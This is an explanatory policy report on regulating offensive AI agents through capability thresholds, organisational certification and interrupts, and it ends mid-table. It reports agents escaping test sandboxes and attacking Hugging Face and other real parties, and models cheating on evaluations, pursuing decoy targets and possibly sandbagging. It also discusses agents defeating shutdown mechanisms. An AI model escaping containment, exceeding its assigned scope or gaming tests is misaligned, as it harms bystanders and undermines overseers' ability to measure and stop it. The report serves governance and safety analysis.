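# Capability thresholds, certification and mandatory kill switches for AI agents with network access

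## What the rules would cover and what it means to stop an agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending requests across a network. By 2026 some agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems without a person choosing each step. The term "offensive agent" covers any agent with this skill, including one that a company runs against its own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human had directed these actions.

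Proposals to govern offensive agents combine three tools. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which extra rules apply. Organisational certification is a finding, by a company, an auditor or a public body, that an organisation meets the conditions for building or using a restricted agent. An interrupt is any software, network or hardware mechanism that slows, suspends or stops an agent. "Kill switch" is the popular name for an interrupt meant for emergencies, and it rarely means a physical switch. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, a company would disable or throttle several technical processes, according to the German broadcaster DW.

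### The parts of an agent

A retailer might use an agent to look for security flaws in its own web shop. The agent's core is a trained model, which consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. The weights do nothing until inference servers, which are computers with specialised chips, load them and run the model to produce outputs. This process is called inference, and the agent cannot make a new decision without it. The retailer probably owns neither the weights nor the servers. It pays a model developer, sends text to the developer's machines and receives text back.

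Text alone has no effect on the web shop. The model acts on the shop through the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue that a model is not an agent until something supplies at least tools to act with and memory to carry information from one call to the next. In the basic arrangement, the harness runs the model in a loop. It passes the model a prompt, the model's output names an action, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result. In the retailer's case, the output might be a request to scan the login page. The harness would then run the scanning tool, and the result would shape the model's next request.

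Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checking and logging, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. Sandboxing and permissions are easy to confuse, but they fail separately. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent's code can reach. Permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking anyone. If the retailer's agent works on a sealed copy of the shop and wipes the copy's database, the permissions have failed but the sandbox has worked. If the agent gets out of the sandbox, requiring human approval for every deletion is of little use, because the escaped process no longer goes through the approval step. A regulator who learns only that a product has a "security layer" cannot tell which of these failures to expect.

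The harness also affects how capable the agent is. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile programming tasks on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also report a preliminary OpenAI finding that, on a test written after the July incident, the measured tendency to attack systems outside the assignment could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production harness and instructions instead of the research set-up. The figure comes from one developer's own test, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating it as a general safety multiplier. Still, both results suggest that a rule that covers only the model leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour.

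An agent usually needs a credential (a password, key or token) to do anything on someone's system. The harness or a connected program normally holds it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of email, where the model only outputs a request and the program with the account sends the message. Perez, a legal scholar, considers that program the natural place to impose a halt. Because it is conventional software, revoking its credential or cutting its connection works whatever the model outputs.

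The remaining part is the network path, the route from the machine running the agent's code to every other machine it can reach. The path can be indirect. OpenAI had switched off internet access in some of its test sandboxes, but the agents inside could reach an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. A definition that covered only the sandbox's own connection would have classed those agents as offline, so "real network access" has to mean the ability to reach systems outside a closed test environment, either directly or through another service.

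### What changes on a real network

Suppose the retailer first tries its agent on a closed test range, a set of dummy machines with no connection to the outside. The agent concludes that the easiest way into the shop is through the company that processes its payments, so it attacks that company. On the range this harms no one, because the payment company is also a dummy. If the agent had internet access, the same model, instructions and reasoning would lead it to attack a real business that never agreed to a test.

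Something close to this happened at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. In 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, as Cyber Daily reported, so 10 in 122 is not a rate to expect from ordinary products. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to a passage of its technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

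A good score on a test range may also overstate what an agent could do to a well-guarded network. After testing Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, AISI cautioned that its ranges have no active defenders, lack defensive tools common in real companies, and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. A sealed range also cannot show whether the agent would have strayed onto a bystander's systems.

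### Four meanings of "stop"

The retailer's agent has now got into the payment company's machines, and someone orders the retailer to stop it. The order could mean any of four actions with different effects.

| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending inference | New decisions by the agent | Programs already running on other machines; tasks already scheduled |
| Cutting network access | Traffic over the blocked route | Inference; traffic over routes nobody has blocked |
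| Revoking credentials | Use of services through those credentials | Access through stolen or newly created credentials that nobody has found |
| Removing programs and accounts left on other machines | The agent's foothold on the machines cleaned | Inference, and with it the chance of a fresh break-in |

Ending inference, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", prevents an agent from responding to anything new, but it does not clean up the payment company's machines. A program that the agent installed there is ordinary software that runs on the company's processors without a model. If the agent scheduled it to copy the customer database at three in the morning, it will do so even if every inference server is off. An account that the agent created stays valid until an administrator closes it, and a copied password works for whoever holds it. Perez notes more generally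 that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, each of which needs closing in turn.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) illustrates how much repair work can remain after an agent is stopped. The company closed the flaws through which the agents had entered, removed their foothold from several clusters of machines and rebuilt the compromised ones. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had touched. OpenAI could not have done any of this by switching off its own model, since the machines and accounts belonged to someone else.

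Ownership also complicates the other kinds of stop. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes interrupts at several levels, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has its own "intervention owner" with technical control, who may be neither the agent's developer nor its user. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can block one network address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader stops cause more collateral damage. The Indian Express (2026) adds that AI systems run across many data centres, with backup systems meant to keep work going through an outage, so no single switch can shut them down.

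The right way to stop an agent depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model through an ordinary account, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that filtering an address or restricting the account's access could suffice. Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its developer and operator did not intend and cannot readily stop, is harder to handle. They may not even know where the system is running. Feldgoise and colleagues think an escaped agent may call for several broad interrupts at once, with more coordination among their owners.

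### How the three devices depend on each other

The capability threshold determines which agents the regime covers, and certification determines which organisations may go ahead with them. The interrupt limits the damage when either judgment is wrong, for example because testers underestimated an agent's capabilities or a certified company was careless.

These three layers of protection can fail together. If a law requires interrupts only for agents above the threshold, an agent that testers wrongly place below it would need neither certification nor an interrupt. A legislator could reduce the problem by requiring a basic interrupt for every agent with real network access and certification only for the more capable ones. The interrupt requirement would then also apply to many harmless products.

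Certification and the interrupt also depend on each other in practice. A certifier who doesn't check whether the applicant can stop its agent has left out one of the main conditions for trusting it. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an official ordering a shutdown must first know where the incident originates, which interrupt would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that interrupt and how to reach them. A certification file could hold much of this in advance, but the official would have no such file for an operator who never applied.

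Perez recounts a case in which the lack of such records made a stop broader than ordered. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) diverted questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could cut off access, but it could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July.

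### Why the proposals restrict access instead of banning the capability

The retailer's agent finds a flaw in the login page and writes a description of it, which could help a programmer repair the page or an attacker break in. OpenAI observes that defensive and offensive work in cybersecurity often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Security specialists call such a capability "dual use". It is hard to see how a developer could train a model to find flaws only for defenders, because finding a flaw is the same task whoever uses the result.

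While under attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruders' log with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards, which did not distinguish incident responders from attackers, blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's weights, so its developer can no longer switch off every copy. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

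A ban on the capability would bind the defenders who obey it and do little about copies already in circulation. The proposals therefore try to control who gets the capability and under what conditions. Companies had begun to do this by early 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of trusted access for defensive work, and Anthropic's split release in June followed a similar logic. One objection is that restricted access favours organisations with the time and staff to qualify, and a small company that discovers an intrusion cannot wait for a certificate.

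### Where the ideas came from

The kill switch comes from industrial safety. Its simplest form is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press, generally safely. Chemical plants needed something more elaborate, because cutting the power to a running reactor can cause the explosion or leak that the operator wanted to avoid. They use a safety instrumented system, in which sensors, control logic and valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. US rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Process plants already combine a measured limit, a test of competence and a means of stopping, much as the AI proposals do.

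Perez, who traces this history, also notes that the two cases differ because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it, while a chemical reaction resists shutdown only through its physics. Even in plants, shutdown systems have proved vulnerable to human attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that was built to reprogram the safety controllers.

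Capability thresholds entered company policy more recently. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it mitigated them. In the extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

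*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) left each company to assess whether it had crossed its own thresholds, with outside evaluators taking part "as appropriate". It did not require companies to get an outside certificate before proceeding, and it contained no procedure for halting a system already in operation. Perez examined the leading developers' safety frameworks in 2026 and found that none yet provided for stopping a model that was already running.

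## Setting the capability threshold

Special rules for offensive agents need a test that separates those agents from ordinary software. The main candidates are the amount of computing used to train the model, the revenue of the company behind it, and the model's measured ability to attack computer systems. The danger comes from that ability, and compute and revenue are only proxies for it. They appeal to legislators because an official can check them without running the model.

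### Compute, revenue and measured ability

Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how much computing it will need, so a compute test can apply before the model exists. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The count of operations comes from the developer's own records.

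However, a model's offensive ability can grow after training ends. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent could use on each task. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. Nobody had retrained the models, so a compute test would have produced the same result in both cases.

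A compute test also fails to cover whoever builds the harness. Under guidance that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harness uses no training compute. Its builder therefore stays outside this rule, however capable the resulting agent is. A test based on the cost of training has the same gaps, and as computing gets cheaper, equally large models fall below the threshold.

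Revenue is even easier to check, since companies already keep accounts, and a revenue test spares start-ups paperwork they can't afford. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Hugging Face used this model to analyse the July attack. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. A threshold of $100 million would barely have covered Z.ai, and one of $500 million would have missed it, while a large retailer with a harmless chatbot would exceed both. Both figures appear in the AI Kill Switch Act.

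Measuring ability avoids these errors but costs far more, because testers need security experts, a sealed network to attack, and a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Tests also become obsolete. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and a model solved it on first use. Testing can also cause harm, as AISI's incident in July showed.

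| Test | Catches | Misses | Cost to administer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute or cost | Large models, even before training | Harnesses, heavy computing at run time, small specialised models | Low: developers' records |
| Company revenue | Established companies that can afford compliance | Capable models from young or small companies | Very low: company accounts |
| Measured offensive ability | Dangerous agents from developers of any size | Abilities that testers fail to draw out | High: experts, sealed networks, access without safeguards |

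Because the tests differ in cost, it makes sense to use them in sequence. Compute or revenue could determine which developers must submit their models for testing, and measured ability could determine which agents face restrictions. The regulator would also need the power to require a smaller developer to submit a model, or a future model like GLM-5.2 might never be tested.

### From single exploits to whole networks

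The simplest ability tests set one problem at a time. In AISI's suite of 96 narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by taking a program apart or attacking a website. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. Eighteen of the 70 suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and 8 normally require an expert with at least ten years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each task.

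In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to AISI figures that Riegler and colleagues cite. The gap of 2.8 percentage points is too small to rank the models, but a threshold at 70% would have restricted only GPT-5.5.

AISI also converts task scores into a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% chance of success at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with 8 months in its estimate the previous November. But by spring the suite was running out of difficult tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer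 than eight hours on every attempt. The longest takes a human 12 hours, so the suite could not measure whether a model had reached a legal threshold of, say, 24 hours.

A model that can complete narrow cyber tasks is not necessarily able to carry out a full attack. A cyber range tests whether it can combine its skills. In AISI's range The Last Ones, an agent must work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

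Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10. AISI later published results in which GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both of those networks were weakly defended. The newest results come from a harder target, Zero Energy, which imitates a research company's network with encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on its machines and separate zones for corporate, management and research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents these results as a rapid advance since April. AISI did not plant a route through the network. An agent starts without a login and must obtain a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password. Mathur's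 *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security staff were watching, that AISI had switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and that a misconfigured router let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into an outer machine. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a better harness or a bigger budget could improve them. This reasonably describes the models' ability, but an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre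 warned against concluding that the models could evade a capable security team.

Other testers use real products instead of simulated networks. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the testing company Irregular, tests models against current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any in the hardest category. The gap was much smaller on a separate set of tasks about evading detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

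Models can score very differently on planted and genuine flaws. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that all nine frontier models the consultancy Booz Allen tested in 2026 scored near the maximum on a planted flaw and zero on an unseen flaw in a large software library. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. If a threshold specified only "finding vulnerabilities", a tester could produce almost any score by choosing which flaws to include.

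### What a pass rate can establish

Suppose a law restricts any model that finishes The Last Ones in at least 20% of attempts. GPT-5.5's 2 out of 10 would seem to put it exactly on the line, but ten attempts say little about how often it would succeed in the long run. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the Wilson interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its limits are

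(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.2 and n = 10, the limits are roughly 6% and 51%. The same formula applied to other results gives the following ranges.

| Successes | Example | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | A model that never finishes | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 6% to 51% |
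| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 76% to 100% |

The results for the earlier and newer versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, so 3 and 6 successes alone would not prove that the newer version was better. AISI's case is stronger because the newer version also completed a range that every earlier model had failed to complete.

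With only ten attempts, the imagined law would often misclassify models. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of scoring fewer than two successes and falling outside the rules. One with a true rate of 10% would have a 26% chance of scoring two or more and being covered by them. Getting 20 successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to between 13% and 29%. AISI put the cost of a long range run at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500, which is little compared with the cost of spending five months building a range.

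The law would also have to settle who bears the remaining uncertainty. It could restrict a model only when the lower limit of the interval exceeds 20%, which favours the developer, or whenever the upper limit does, which favours the public. Under the stricter rule, a model that failed all ten attempts would still be restricted, because the upper limit would be 28%. The model would have to fail 16 out of 16 attempts to bring that limit below 20%.

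A deeper problem is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over ten attempts, that chance is 89% if p is 20%, and 46% if p is only 6%. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that low success rates can still be profitable because agents can probe thousands of targets at little extra cost. In practice, attempts may not be independent, because a company might notice the first failure and close the hole, or the same obstacle might block the agent every time.

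For a criminal choosing among many victims, then, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one success within a realistic budget. The number of tokens matters as much as the number of attempts. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who allowed only 10 million would have recorded no successes for any model, even over a thousand attempts. A usable threshold therefore has to specify the range, the token budget, the number of attempts and the rule for handling uncertainty. It could also count partial progress, because a rising average number of completed steps can give warning before a model finishes for the first time. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its first ten attempts.

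### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The leading developers have mostly avoided a numerical pass rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It promises such safeguards for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

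OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical cyber level, either of which is enough. One is to produce, without human help, working exploits for zero-day flaws (those the software's maker does not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The other is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, and someone has to decide what counts as "many" or "hardened".

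OpenAI's handling of Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, shows how that judgment works in practice. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because answers to that test might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new one from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user account, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

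Irregular, which tested the same model with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's browser test, the exploit worked with the browser's content sandbox switched off. The two findings may be compatible, since the targets and methods differed, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "hardened". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have cited Irregular's conclusion. OpenAI was more cautious, and the phrase "cannot rule out" resembles a rule based on the upper limit of an interval.

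In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also criticized the High level for requiring automation, since AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could replace them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

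Google DeepMind builds its policy around "Critical Capability Levels", which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties to the severe risks a model could pose without additional mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the addition but criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

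Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Riegler and colleagues describe, rates methods of bypassing a model's safeguards from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much capability the method adds, how broad the gain is, and how easily others could discover and use the method. A method scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a similar harness and a reasonable time. The scale rates bypasses rather than whole models, but a regulator could also compare models with a public baseline. The drawback is that as public tools improve, the same ability receives a lower score even though it remains just as harmful to a victim.

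Vague language is common in AI developers' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. In California, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a court would have trouble finding a violation if the threshold can't be measured.

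### How much comes from the harness

All these company thresholds apply to a model, but a model cannot attack anything without a harness. Riegler and colleagues argue that regulators therefore measure the wrong thing. Their main experiment used a model with only 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on a consumer laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine different security flaws and had several copies of the model look for them.

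In the full set-up, pattern-matching rules flagged suspicious code, and copies of the model examined it in different roles. Other software fed the program many malformed inputs, many of them prepared by hand, while a detector recorded memory errors. The combination found all nine flaws in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the matching rules, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. Without these, the model triggered none of the flaws, though it correctly identified two of the nine vulnerable lines.

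The experiment clearly shows that evaluators who give a combined system one score can credit the model with work done by other software. It is weaker evidence that a harness can turn a weak model into a dangerous attacker. Conventional tools made most of the discoveries, and the one finding credited to the model duplicated another component's. The researchers had also refined the set-up over five versions against the same nine flaws. They accept that the perfect score does not generalise and base their argument on the gap between the two configurations.

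More capable models provide better evidence. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. On a benchmark of 89 computer tasks, publicly ranked harnesses running the same model had success rates from 20% to 80%. AgentFlow also improved a harness around an open-weight model until the agent found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. The search used 192 specialised chips for a week, far more computing power than a hobbyist would normally have. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that the unit of risk is the model together with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy.

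The model also matters. On FrontierCyber, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the number of solved challenges, and on Zero Energy the newer models succeeded where the older one always failed. Riegler and colleagues do not claim that harnesses matter more than models, and they consider restrictions on models necessary but insufficient.

Supporters of model-level restrictions reply that the restrictions at least delay attackers. Riegler and colleagues agree, but argue that the delay is shorter than policymakers assume, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Another reply is that building a good harness takes expertise, so withholding the best models still stops the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues answer that states and organised criminals have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once someone publishes it. Even so, the restrictions keep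 some value, since ordinary criminals also do a great deal of damage. A final objection is that attackers will ignore any duty to test their harnesses. Riegler and colleagues concede this, but the duty they propose would fall on the companies, testers and buyers who produce or rely on capability figures.

Certifying the model and harness together makes most sense for deployed agents. The retailer's agent might be harmless with a tool that reads the retailer's own web pages and dangerous with one that can scan any address on the internet, yet a certificate for the model alone would be the same in both cases. But a popular model may run in thousands of harnesses, and no public body could test every combination on a range like Zero Energy. A regulator could test each model in the strongest harness available to decide whether it crosses the threshold, then examine the harness, tools and permissions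 of each organisation that wants to use the model.

Someone must also be responsible for that second examination. Riegler and colleagues would give the duty to whoever assembles the harness, because that party controls the system and can foresee what it will do. EU law has no clear category for that party. For example, placing a product on the market is one of the events that trigger a provider's duties, but a company that builds a harness purely for internal use never does this.

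### Underperformance and re-testing

A test can show that an agent has a capability but cannot rule it out, because another tester with better prompts or a larger budget may succeed. Many underestimates are accidental. In AISI's narrow suite, around 8% of tasks were solved only when the agent could use at least 10 million tokens. A refusal can also look like inability. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model adapted for cyber work carried out the same task.

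Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may earn a point for a skill it lacks by looking up the answer, or it may show more offensive skill than the task required by attacking the test's own infrastructure. OpenAI placed decoy targets around some very hard tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests. A tester who counted only solved tasks would record these runs as failures, so someone has to read the logs as well.

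Automated grading can also exaggerate danger. Riegler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, with 225 attacks designed to extract harmful instructions. Another AI model scored 40% of the attacks as successful. One of the researchers read the answers to those attacks and found no usable harmful content; the AI judge had often scored well-organised refusals as compliance. A threshold based on the automatic score would have penalised Claude Sonnet 4 for these answers.

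Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to correct. A model might do this if it recognises a test and its training has given it a reason to hide an ability. A model could plausibly recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI described how an agent called OpenClaw, confined to a sandbox, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. AISI has examined ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A developer that would prefer a model to fail a test can produce the same effect without any deception by the model, by choosing a small token budget or a poor harness.

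A regulator can limit both kinds of underestimate by requiring developers to publish the test conditions and show how scores change as the computing budget rises. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the agent's capability. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra computing no longer helps an agent complete harder tasks. Outside testers should also be allowed to try to beat the developer's score with their own harnesses. They might still miss some capabilities, but it would be harder for a developer to get a low score on purpose.

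Models and agents should be re-tested after changes that could alter the result, even if the product's name stays the same. The jump in Mythos Preview's results came from a later version of the same model, so each substantially retrained version needs a new test before it gets network access. A deployed agent should also be re-tested when it gets a new harness, a new tool or broader permissions. A large fall in token prices should also prompt a new test, because more people can then afford expensive attacks even if the model hasn't changed.

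A fixed expiry date would cover improvements that nobody reports, such as a better harness built by an outsider. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months implies that the best models' time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. That figure describes progress across successive models rather than improvement in any one model, but it suggests that reviewing the tests annually would be too slow. Once several models complete a range in every run, as with Zero Energy, the range can still confirm that a new model is above the threshold but can no longer distinguish among models above it.

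## Certifying organisations before they get access

A hospital's security team and a criminal can use the same offensive agent, so somebody has to decide who may run it. "Certification" can refer to three decisions. A user certificate covers an organisation that wants to run an offensive agent, such as the retailer with its web shop. A developer certificate is issued before release and covers either the company that trains the model or one particular model. An auditor certificate covers whoever checks the other two. By December 2026 only user certificates were in everyday use, and the companies that sell the models were issuing them.

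### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet users

OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only route to less restricted models. In April, the company started expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Since August it has had two main tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming a reported flaw. Daybreak Red is for attacks authorised by the system's owner, including penetration tests.

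Any adult can apply for Blue, but OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations. Applicants may have to prove their identity, describe the security work they plan to do and name the account they will use. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) adds legal attestations, monitoring and, from 1 September, a hardware security key for every individual account. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

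Blue and Red approval give organisations very different access. A request can fail because filters outside the model block it or because the model itself refuses. In August, Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested how often each model carried out requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests under ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue, so Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. This is OpenAI's own test, and it measures compliance more than skill.

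The tier an organisation needs now also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but an organisation needs Red to get the same effect on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, requires a separate approval on top of Red. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rates this model Critical and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. After an organisation is approved, the ordinary safeguards stay in place until an administrator switches on the extra access for particular people or projects.

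Anthropic at first offered its strongest cyber model, Mythos Preview, by invitation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received the model in April to search for flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It later invited another 150 organisations, including water and power companies and healthcare providers. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each of these had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

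Anthropic was already taking applications for reduced safeguards on some of its less capable models. In October it extended that process to the Mythos models and divided it into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
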